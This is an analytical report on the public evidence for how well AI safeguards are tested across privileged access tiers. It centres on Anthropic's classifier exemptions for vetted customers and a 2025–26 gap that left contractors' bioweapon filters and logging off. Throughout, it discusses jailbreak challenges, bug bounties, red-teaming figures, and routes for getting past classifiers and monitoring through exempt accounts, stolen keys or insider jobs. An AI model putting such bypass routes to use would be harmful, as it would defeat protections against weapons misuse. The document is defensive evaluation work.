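# Public evidence on how well AI safeguards for enterprise, fine-tuning and partner customers are tested

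## Access tiers and what testing a safeguard means

Companies that build large AI models give different customers different kinds of access. Ordinary users of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT get a model with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A drug company, however, may want the biology filters turned off for its researchers, and a bank may refuse to let the developer store its conversations. An *access tier* is a class of users who use a model under the same terms, safeguards and monitoring. The *default tier* is what anyone gets by signing up for the public product, and a *privileged tier* is any access with fewer or different safeguards than the default.

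Developers publish a good deal about how well the default tier withstands attack, but they don't always do the same for other tiers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for a small group of partners. The launch announcement gave several sets of test results for Fable 5's safeguards, including results from more than 1,000 hours of attacks by outside hackers. For Mythos 5, it named the partner programme and described plans to widen it, but gave no test results on whether an unauthorised person could gain access.

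### The tiers

The default tier consists of public chat and the public API (application programming interface). In public chat, the form of access most people know, a subscriber to one of the Claude plans types a question to Fable 5. Software developers use the API to reach the same model from their own programs, with the same safeguards on.

Enterprise customers generally use the same model as other customers, but under different data terms. Many ask for *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs. In a September 2026 product post, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered eligible customers this term on Fable 5 until it could roll out a scheme that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account.

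Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples the customer chooses. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two checks on fine-tuning for its less capable models: a filter on the training data and an automated test of the finished model. Anthropic turns them off in a very few cases that it considers especially low-risk.

The same document covers two tiers with real-time filters off. One is the vetted *exemption*, permission for a customer to use a model without some or all of those filters; a large life sciences company can draw on up to 10,000 of them. The other is government cloud. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks, and Anthropic will serve it there, no filters required, to as many authorised users as it has capacity for. (Millions of people hold the relevant US clearances.)

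Partner-only models, such as Mythos 5, go to organisations that the developer has picked or approved. Another example is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model that only approved research organisations and government bodies can use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Contractors also need access to models, although they are not customers. Developers hire outside firms whose workers rate a model's answers or try to provoke bad ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a press account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly 50,000 such workers had access to Claude models without the biological filters over eleven months.

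### The layers of protection

The safeguard closest to the model is *refusal training*, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. It applies in every tier unless someone retrains the model, but it is weak on its own. Anthropic notes in its February report that most current models' refusals can be defeated by many publicly known *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompting strategies that get past safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. OpenAI deliberately relaxed this safeguard in GPT-Rosalind-5.5, training the model to answer sophisticated biology questions but still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon.

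*Classifier guards* are separate models that read inputs and outputs as they pass and block harmful ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff sort possible uses into those that are prohibited, those that may be legitimate but are close to the threat, and those that are plainly acceptable. They generate synthetic prompts and answers for each category, then train language models on these to block the harmful exchanges and allow the permitted ones. When a guard on Fable 5 blocks an exchange, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Because a guard is separate from the main model, the developer can exempt one customer by switching it off for them, without changing anyone else's access.

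A developer can also check stored conversations with slower classifiers, which have more time and computing power than a real-time guard. These can catch more, though only after the event, and can link events that look harmless individually. In its September post, Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The company's view of offline monitoring has changed. In February 2026 it wrote that it had "de-emphasized" the method for jailbreaks because the results were not actionable enough. By June it was requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on Mythos-class models, and by September it was accommodating enterprise customers who could not accept that requirement.

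Account enforcement depends on the earlier layers because a developer can only act on misuse it has noticed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, account termination. For exempt customers, Anthropic also reserves the right to turn their safeguards back on. Under the new enterprise scheme, automated flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

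The last layer is customer vetting, which happens before any of the others apply. Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. OpenAI asks about the applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access. A *trusted access programme* is a scheme that checks who a user is and then relaxes certain refusals or blocks.

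Going by these examples, the tiers typically keep the following layers. A dash means that the developer's account, or the press account for contractors, gives no definite information.

| Tier | Refusal training | Classifier guards | Review of stored logs | Account enforcement | Customer vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat and API (Fable 5) | Yes | Yes | Yes, 30 days | Developer | Checks for fraudulent accounts |
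| Enterprise contract | Yes | Yes | None under zero retention; automated under the new scheme | Flags go to the customer | Eligibility terms |
| Fine-tuning (less capable Claude models) | Retraining may weaken it | — | — | Developer | Case by case, if the checks are off |
| Vetted exemption | Yes | Some or all off | "Ongoing monitoring" | Developer can restore guards | Yes |
| Partner-only (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) | Narrower | No real-time blocking | Varies with the deployment | Developer can revoke access | Yes |
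| Government cloud (Claude Gov) | — | Not required | — | — | Government clearance |
| Contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | — | Off | Off | — | By outside vendors |

When an access tier runs without classifier guards, vetting has to provide most of the protection. OpenAI, for example, calls its trusted access arrangements for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "the primary safeguard". A good test result for the classifiers on the public product, even after many hours of attacks, therefore gives outsiders almost no information about a tier that runs without them.

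### Three kinds of test

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. Testers often use a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training, to learn how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. In one trial that Anthropic describes in the February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had the internet, and the other group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The control group scored 25% on the graders' rubric and the Claude group scored 63%, although every participant made errors that would have caused the plan to fail. These results are useful evidence about the model's capabilities, but they don't show whether any safeguard works, because the safeguards were removed for the trial.

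A *robustness test* measures how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set out five principles for this testing in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. AISI also published a template of questions for developers to work through. Anthropic found that its guards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but noted that the evaluation involved no attempts to evade them. That result shows only that the guards recognise undisguised requests. Anthropic's separate jailbreak tests address robustness because the attacker keeps changing approach.

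An *access-control test* checks whether the wrong person can obtain, borrow or steal privileged access. Testers might apply under a false company name, try to trick an employee out of a password, or look for a key that still works after its owner has left. Anthropic considers this kind of attack in the February report and judges it "unlikely, though not implausible", based on its vetting, its monitoring and the security it demands of trusted customers. The published text reports no test of any of these measures. The blogger thezvi (2026) commented in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there was a good chance they had found access without classifiers rather than used a jailbreak. This has some support, since Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key for models outside their assigned work.

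An access tier can do well on tests of capability and robustness without anyone testing its access controls. Suppose Marlow Therapeutics, an invented company with 300 biologists, wants a partner-only biology model. Before release, the developer measures the model's capabilities and finds them below its highest danger threshold. It then hires experts to attack the model's remaining refusals, and after some weeks they have found no universal jailbreak. The developer publishes both results. Marlow fills in a form, the developer confirms that the company exists and has a security policy, and 300 accounts open. Nobody has tested whether a fake company's application would be approved, or whether a biologist who left Marlow three months ago can still log in. Someone who stole one of these accounts could get much of the model's biology knowledge without a jailbreak, because the developer trained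 the model to provide it.

There is less public evidence on the real GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than on Marlow. OpenAI gives capability scores and describes the vetting and monitoring, but Rosalind's card has no robustness results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the general model OpenAI used to train Rosalind, includes a section on robustness, part of which covers jailbreaks.

### Where the evidence appears

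Most of the public evidence comes from developers. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. One card can cover two access tiers, as when Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, so readers have to check which configuration each result applies to.

A *risk report* is Anthropic's company-wide assessment of catastrophic risk, first published in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for such risks, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy requires each report to describe the safeguards on each model in scope and discuss how effective they are. Because this requirement is set per model, a report could meet it without covering each access tier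 separately.

Developers also write launch announcements and product posts, which are often the only public description of a new tier. Their threat intelligence reports describe misuse they detected. The September 2026 edition from Anthropic (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such cases show that detection works some of the time, but not how much misuse it misses.

Outside bodies publish less, and often address a narrower question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automating research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a check on the developer, but it addresses a different danger from misuse by privileged customers. AISI tests safeguards directly, and its *Making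 safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Journalists and bloggers mostly work from the developers' documents, so a press story about a risk report is not separate evidence.

### Four questions, and what a blank answer means

Claims about a privileged tier are easier to assess when they specify the tier, the safeguard, who tested it and what result the tester published. Some claims include only part of this. Anthropic, for example, regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check that the classifier guards block the same content on each. The tier (customers who come through a cloud provider), the safeguard and the tester are all clear, but the February report gives no result.

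That example also shows that a developer may have run a test even if it published no result, since here it describes the test but leaves out the outcome. Elsewhere it may leave out the test as well. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact material to meet legal duties (such as export controls, national security rules and contracts), to protect trade secrets or privacy, and to keep dangerous details from attackers. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. The February report has redaction notices beside its description of manual vetting and its count of smaller exemptions, and one entire section on safeguards is missing. The redacted text could contain test results, or only a fuller account of the procedure. Anthropic's policy promises the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and METR saw non-public material for its review.

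A gap in a report isn't evidence that a test took place, either, because the developer may have overlooked the subject and so couldn't have marked the omission. Anthropic's February report didn't mention the contractors' platforms, and no redaction explained their absence. In August, Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

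## Anthropic's classifier exemptions for vetted customers

Anthropic exempted some customers from its biological-weapons filters when it turned them on in May 2025. Its two fullest accounts of those exemptions, a safeguards report from that month and the February 2026 risk report, also cover ordinary users, so readers can compare the evidence for the two groups within each report.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company had met the deployment requirements of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which apply to models that might significantly help someone with a basic science background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those weapons-related abilities. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put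 significant obstacles in the way. It considered the most likely route to be a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search, and nearly all the test results it published concern that route.

### Attacks on the default tier

The best-known figures come from a public challenge in which Anthropic put a model behind its classifiers, set eight questions about chemical weapons, and invited people to get detailed answers. A grader scored each answer against a rubric and gave the attacker feedback. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, and averaged 50 hours. Even attackers who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active effort for the last one.

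The answers that successful attackers obtained were usually worse than those from an unguarded, helpful-only model. On the sixth question, the attackers averaged 6.0 rubric points and the helpful-only model averaged 9.6. Anthropic describes the gap as consistent, but its table shows an exception on the second question, where the attackers averaged 4.8 and the helpful-only model 4.4. The company points out that attackers moved on as soon as an answer passed, rather than trying to improve it.

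The 50-hour average comes from a challenge that tested earlier classifiers, built in a similar way, which Anthropic emphasised were not the ones it had deployed. The deployed classifiers are smaller, and Anthropic set a lower target for how many harmless requests they may block. Either change could make them easier to beat. The challenge also used a different set of questions, since Anthropic at first aimed the deployed classifiers only at biological weapons.

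Anthropic ran automated tests on classifiers that were candidates for release. Staff disguised 25 harmful biology questions with various known jailbreak methods, producing about 10,000 prompts. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts or the answers to them, so about 30 got past. That is a good score against known methods, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers would perform against a person who changes approach after an attempt fails.

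Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a bug bounty that rewards hackers for jailbreaking the model. Approved hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a version of the model on which Anthropic can watch their attempts and train against them. They try to get informative answers to eight biology questions that the guards would normally block, and an automated check judges whether they succeed. Jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions can still earn money, which keeps people trying. The top payment was $26,000 in May 2025 and $45,000 by February 2026, when the programme was averaging more than 100 active hackers a month.

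The bounty and other red-teaming found jailbreaks, and Anthropic acknowledged that fixing them took longer than it had hoped. In 2025 it expected to repair many weaknesses within one to ten days. In one test, training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and this kind of retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. By February 2026 Anthropic had repaired every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, and it knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation.

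*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic staff, reports red-teaming results for four versions of the guards. It counts a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
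|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier: reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage: a cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production: the screen reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

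Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. One success is too few to show that this system is harder to break than the previous one. If the two were equally breakable per attempt, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about half the time.

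According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers can do. thezvi noticed something similar in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, where the UK AI Security Institute appeared to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

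The evidence on the default tier has real weaknesses, but Anthropic published enough detail for outsiders to find them, including how many attempts it counted and what it treated as a success.

### What the policy asked for

Guards this broad interfere with legitimate biology. In the May 2025 tests, they blocked 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions that leaves out some clearly hazardous information, so a working virologist could expect to be blocked often. Exemptions solve that problem. Anthropic says they also benefit the default tier, because people with a legitimate reason to get past a guard can apply for an exemption instead of looking for a jailbreak.

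The version of the policy in force in May 2025 set separate requirements for general access and for trusted users. Its red-teaming requirement applied only to "generally accessible systems", so it did not require Anthropic to red-team the exempt tier. For trusted users, Anthropic had to set criteria for who could have a model with reduced safeguards and demonstrate that other controls would give "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested controls such as vetting, monitoring, log retention and an incident response procedure.

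In an appendix, Anthropic matched each requirement with its evidence. For red-teaming, it cited two sections of test results. For trusted users, it cited only a two-sentence section called "Access Controls". There, Anthropic says that some users have a business need for models without the real-time guards and that it vets these users manually. It does not compare the protection vetting gives with that on the default tier.

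Anthropic gave more detail on the procedure in its companion report on ASL-3, where it wrote that its approach met the goal of "establishing criteria" for trusted users. That statement addresses the first demand but not the second, which is for a demonstration. The public safeguards report is redacted, so an internal version may contain the demonstration.

In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Vetting would act as a "compensating control" wherever Anthropic relaxed a safeguard. By May 2025, the company also required an established relationship, in addition to the checks on legitimacy, basic security and past conduct. Customers who passed would get "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", which suggests that some safeguards could stay in place.

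In November 2025, Anthropic also added criteria for whether an organisation's activities, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. That month it also stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and began granting exemptions to individual employees who "demonstrably require" them. The February report does not give the number of people who had unfiltered access in the first six months, before these changes.

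Anthropic still reviews security at the organisation level. It is unclear from the public text whether Anthropic or the employer decides which employees qualify, but the full version may explain this, since there is a redaction notice beside the new criteria.

Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. For biological weapons of known types, the new standard calls for a strong argument that the company's products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for a case that the safeguards are hard to jailbreak, and for precautions against theft of the model. The general wording covers exempt customers, but the standard has no separate provision for them.

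### Who was exempt in February 2026

The February report divides exempt users into three groups.

| Group | Number of users | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| One major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic reviews the company and limits access to individual employees |
| Claude Gov, on classified US networks | As many as Anthropic has capacity for | The US government, through security clearances |
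| All others | A few hundred | Anthropic, by manual vetting |

The figure of 10,000 is a ceiling, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those exemptions are in use. This one company, which the report doesn't name, still accounts for more than nine in ten of the exemptions available outside government, so the safety of the commercial tier depends heavily on how well that company manages its accounts.

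Claude Gov users go through substantial initial vetting and continuing checks. They can reach the model only over isolated networks, from sites that meet the government's standards for highly sensitive information, so a stolen password alone would not give access. The report's alignment assessment of Claude Gov covers sabotage by the model, not misuse by a cleared person.

### Why Anthropic thinks misuse of an exemption is unlikely

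Both reports list ways an attacker might get sustained help from Claude. In "threat variant 4", the attacker exploits an exemption for trusted users, either by becoming an approved customer or by taking advantage of one, for example by stealing an API key. In May 2025 Anthropic judged this "overall unlikely". In February 2026 it changed the wording to "unlikely, though not implausible", and added that it expected to grant more exemptions and would need to keep improving its process.

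Both versions rely on the same protections, including monitoring for leaked keys, and neither reports test results for any of them. After nine months of experience, Anthropic had become slightly more cautious but had published no new evidence.

The argument takes up one short paragraph in each report. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Making a biological weapon takes months, and a non-expert would need the model's help many times along the way.
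2. To get that help from an unfiltered account, an attacker has to pass Anthropic's vetting or take over the access of someone who has passed it.
3. Vetting turns away nearly all attackers who apply.
4. Exempt customers protect their keys well, and Anthropic finds out about many of the keys that do leak.
5. Anthropic watches how exempt customers use the model, so it would notice an attacker in time and could turn the guards back on.

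If all five hold, the conclusion is reasonable. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

Anthropic based its view of the timescale on advice from outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It says it isn't confident about whether a short burst of help could be enough. thezvi thinks it could, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps that a single conversation might get them past. On the default tier, the guards aim to block even brief requests for dangerous help, but exempt accounts don't have that protection. If thezvi is right, someone with a stolen key to an exempt account could do damage before anyone had time to notice.

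The second premise overlooks insiders. An employee with a legitimate exemption who decides to misuse it doesn't need to fool Anthropic or steal anything, and Anthropic's account of variant 4 doesn't clearly cover this person. Individual exemptions help by reducing the number of employees with access, but a security review of the employer can reveal little about the intentions of one scientist among thousands.

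No public evidence shows how many attackers the vetting would stop. Neither report gives the number of applications or rejections, or describes an attempt to get a false application approved. Screening failed elsewhere at Anthropic during the same period, when outside vendors hired contractors who worked without the filters, but the company's own vetting of exempt customers is a different process and may be much better.

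Anthropic pays threat intelligence firms to search the deep and dark web for leaked keys, and in particular for markets that sell keys from exempt organisations. This is the only check it lists under the heading of whether its access controls are sufficient. The searches could catch a thief who advertises a key for sale, but would probably miss one who keeps the key and uses it. The report doesn't say how many leaked keys the searches have found, and it would be hard to interpret a report that they had found none. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its searches for jailbreaks, where it can't tell whether it found none because none exist or because it couldn't get into the places where people trade them.

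The risk that an exemption falls into the wrong hands rises with the number of exemptions. If, purely for illustration, each exemption had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 3% with 300 exempt users and about 63% with 10,000. Most thieves would have no interest in pathogens, so the danger of a weapon is far lower than either figure, but it also rises with the number of exemptions.

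### Monitoring exempt customers

The fifth premise is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the February 2026 report. Anthropic called offline monitoring an "important backstop" in May 2025 but had de-emphasised it by February 2026. Yet the report's paragraph on variant 4 relies on "ongoing monitoring of usage by trusted customers".

Both statements could be true. The passage on de-emphasis is about offline monitoring used to spot jailbreaks and measure how often people discover them. Exempt customers don't need to jailbreak a classifier that is switched off, so Anthropic may have kept a separate system for monitoring their accounts. For instance, it could leave the classifiers running on those accounts and record what they flag without blocking anything, which would fit the 2025 phrase about exemptions from "certain classifier actions".

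This reading seems more likely, but the public text doesn't confirm it. If one system did both jobs instead, the argument about variant 4 depends on a safeguard that Anthropic had already cut back. The details may be in the section on safeguards, which Anthropic redacted completely.

Whether exempt customers are still monitored matters a lot, because they have few other safeguards. The October 2024 plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a process for detecting and responding to jailbreaks afterwards. An exemption removes the real-time classifiers. The jailbreak response process relies on information from the slower monitoring and the bug bounty, and the bounty covers only the model guarded by classifiers. Without monitoring, the exempt tier would have little left apart from vetting and refusal training.

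Even with a dedicated monitoring system, misuse would be harder to detect on exempt accounts than on the default tier. A detailed question about growing a dangerous virus stands out on an ordinary account, but at a vaccine company it may be part of someone's normal work, so the system would have to distinguish attackers from researchers who ask similar questions. Neither report gives a detection rate for exempt accounts or the length of time Anthropic keeps their logs.

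Logs may not exist where safeguards are turned off. The Next Web reported that on the contractors' platforms, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. No public evidence suggests that customer exemptions work the same way, but a developer would have to check.

### Vetting in place of filtering

Anthropic's best reply is that vetting substitutes for the classifiers. Classifiers are useful on the default tier because the company knows almost nothing about most users there, and some may be dangerous. It knows much more about an exempt organisation, which has an established relationship with the company and a record of following its rules. The exempt group is also smaller than the general public, far fewer of its members are likely to want a weapon, and Anthropic knows whom to contact if something looks wrong.

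The reply is stronger because the two kinds of failure spread differently. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can use it until Anthropic repairs the classifiers, which has sometimes taken longer than the company hoped. A stolen key gives access to whoever holds it, and Anthropic can cancel it. Leaving the filters on for everybody also has a drawback. In its discussion of novel weapons, Anthropic warns that blocking every relevant use could seriously hold back beneficial life sciences research.

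These are good reasons to have exemptions, and they make it plausible that misuse is rare. But a successful attacker would get more from an exempt account than from most jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks on the classifiers, because it had to piece together scattered requests and disguise its answers. A person with an exempt account doesn't have to hide anything from a classifier, so the model can work closer to full strength.

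The reply also doesn't demonstrate that the alternative controls give equivalent assurance, as the 2025 policy required. Anthropic could have tested them. Besides sending in fake applications, staff could plant a marked key on a criminal market and time how long the threat intelligence firms take to report it. They could also mix staged weapons questions into a consenting customer's traffic and measure how many the monitoring flags. The October 2024 plan already included a similar exercise, in which outside testers would simulate insider attacks on Anthropic's own systems. The number of hours Anthropic took to notice a stolen key would be a rough counterpart to the 50 hours from the public challenge.

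### After February 2026

It is unclear whether the number of exemptions has grown as Anthropic expected. Two detailed accounts of its August 2026 risk report, by The Next Web and thezvi, give no exemption count, and thezvi notes that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports. The February numbers are the latest in these sources, though the August report may include a newer figure.

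Demand for exemptions has probably increased. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, says the model still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and so isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic promised to close this gap through "trusted access pathways". The post also says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The most capable model in the February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. Customers who get Fable 5 through the new pathways may therefore have relaxed safeguards on a considerably stronger model than the one Anthropic had in mind when it called misuse of an exemption unlikely.

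## The 2025–26 gap in safeguards for Anthropic's contractors

From May 2025 to April 2026, Claude's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors as well as exempt customers. Outside vendors had hired the contractors to help train and test the models. Anthropic had not intended to exempt them, and disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web, which quotes the report at length, puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. That number of people is nearly five times the maximum number of exemptions that Anthropic had reported in February for customers outside government.

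### One setting, two safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists contractors' work as preference selection (choosing the better answer), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. This matters because someone who only rates a fixed set of answers has little chance to ask about weapons.

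The contractors' traffic carried a flag, a label on a request that determines how other systems handle it. Anthropic meant this flag for internal use only. A developer might want such a flag so that its staff can study a model without safeguards intervening and run tests without setting off alarms. On the contractors' platforms, the flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off logging. The traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", Anthropic writes in a passage quoted by The Next Web.

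Losing both safeguards at once made the gap much harder to notice. In Anthropic's May 2025 plan, offline classifiers were supposed to catch what the real-time guards missed, but a single setting disabled both. Staff watching for misuse would have seen no alerts from the contractors' platforms, just as if the guards had been working and every contractor had been honest. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them later if it had a reason to.

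The gap began in the month that Anthropic launched the guards, so the guards had never worked on these platforms. Anthropic could have discovered this on the first day by logging in as a contractor and sending a prompt that the classifiers should block. It already ran a similar check on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It could also have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers screened. The contractors' platforms alone would have produced a difference of about 400,000 a day.

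### Who vetted the contractors

The vendors did the vetting. In another passage quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic writes that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the people Anthropic had built the safeguards to stop. CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

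According to a footnote in the August report, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. These are Anthropic's judgements about the vendors' procedures. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi describes a test of those procedures, such as a job application under a false name. Even so, Anthropic has been more open about the vendors' screening than about its own vetting of exempt customers.

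The policy in force when the gap began required Anthropic to give users with reduced safeguards other controls that offered equivalent assurance. Anthropic neither vetted the contractors itself nor monitored them, and they were a large group to leave unmonitored. If each person's access had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending up in the wrong hands, the invented rate used earlier for exempt customers, at least one such case among 50,000 people over eleven months would be about 99% likely. However, few of the people behind such cases would want a biological weapon.

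It is unclear how much the vetting has improved. The footnote's phrase "before April 2026" implies that something changed that month, but the two accounts of the report don't say what. The passage on crowd workers in the September 2026 system card covers fair pay and safe working conditions, which Anthropic writes into its contracts with the platforms, but doesn't mention security screening.

### The search for misuse

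After discovering the gap, Anthropic checked whether anyone had used it by having Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reports a breakdown of these, and the number of red-teaming transcripts can be calculated from it by subtraction.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Staff reading, as reported |
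|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

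The search gives the most direct evidence about the 62 transcripts that came from neither red-teaming nor Anthropic's own teams. In these cases, the contractor had no obvious reason to ask about dangerous biology. Staff read all 62, so if a contractor had openly asked for help with a weapon during ordinary rating work and the model had flagged it, a person would have seen it.

The evidence on red-teaming is weaker. If a fraction *p* of those transcripts showed real misuse, the chance that 30 random ones would all be clean is (1 − *p*)^30. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095, so finding nothing in 30 transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in nearly one in ten. Because the 30 came from a group of only 378, the exact upper limit is 34 transcripts. This is a worst case, not an estimate. Anthropic could have removed the uncertainty by reading the other 348, which would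 have taken a few people a few days.

Staff read only 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, although the footnote names red-teaming as the kind of job that would have given an attacker access. Even if staff had read them all, they would have struggled to tell an attacker from an honest red-teamer. A red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information in as many ways as possible, so both would produce much the same transcripts. Staff would need to know more about the person, such as whether they kept asking after the exercise ended or kept returning to one pathogen that nobody had assigned.

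Neither account explains how the reviewers determined that 757 transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams. The company has good reasons to trust its employees more than a vendor's recruits, but the gap arose because contractor traffic carried a label meant for internal traffic, so it matters how the reviewers told the two apart.

### What the screening model may have missed

All these figures are for transcripts that the model flagged. As far as the two accounts show, staff didn't read the rest, so the main uncertainty is how often the model failed to flag a harmful transcript.

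Suppose the model catches each harmful transcript independently with probability *s*. If there were *N* harmful transcripts outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams, the model would miss all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*. The table gives the largest *N* for which that probability is at least 5%, assuming staff recognise misuse when they read it.

| Share of harmful transcripts the model catches | Harmful transcripts that could have gone unnoticed |
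|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

On these assumptions, even a screen that catches only one in five harmful transcripts would make it unlikely that there were more than 13. A persistent attacker who held 50 incriminating conversations would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting all of them past the same screen. Anthropic thinks that a non-expert would need to ask for help many times over months to make a biological weapon. If so, its search probably would have caught such a person.

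The result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. A contractor hired to rate chemistry answers might ask one innocent-looking question about growing cells each week. If the model misses the first question, it will probably miss the others for the same reason, and the 50 conversations are then no easier to catch than one. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would help reveal such a pattern, but neither account mentions doing so. The Next Web also describes the screen as reading the human side of the conversation. Anthropic's newer classifier guards read a question together with its answer. Without the answer, a vague question that drew a dangerous one would be easier to miss.

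The reassurance from short conversations also depends on Anthropic's view that attackers need sustained help, which thezvi disputes.

Anthropic may have measured the miss rate, but neither account gives one. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would be a poor way to measure it, because misuse is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one transcript in a million is harmful, staff would have to read about three million and find no harmful ones. It would take much less work to plant known harmful requests among the transcripts and count how many the model flags. The red-teaming exercises could also serve as a test. If Anthropic knows how many of them involved biological weapons, it can calculate what share of those were among the 378.

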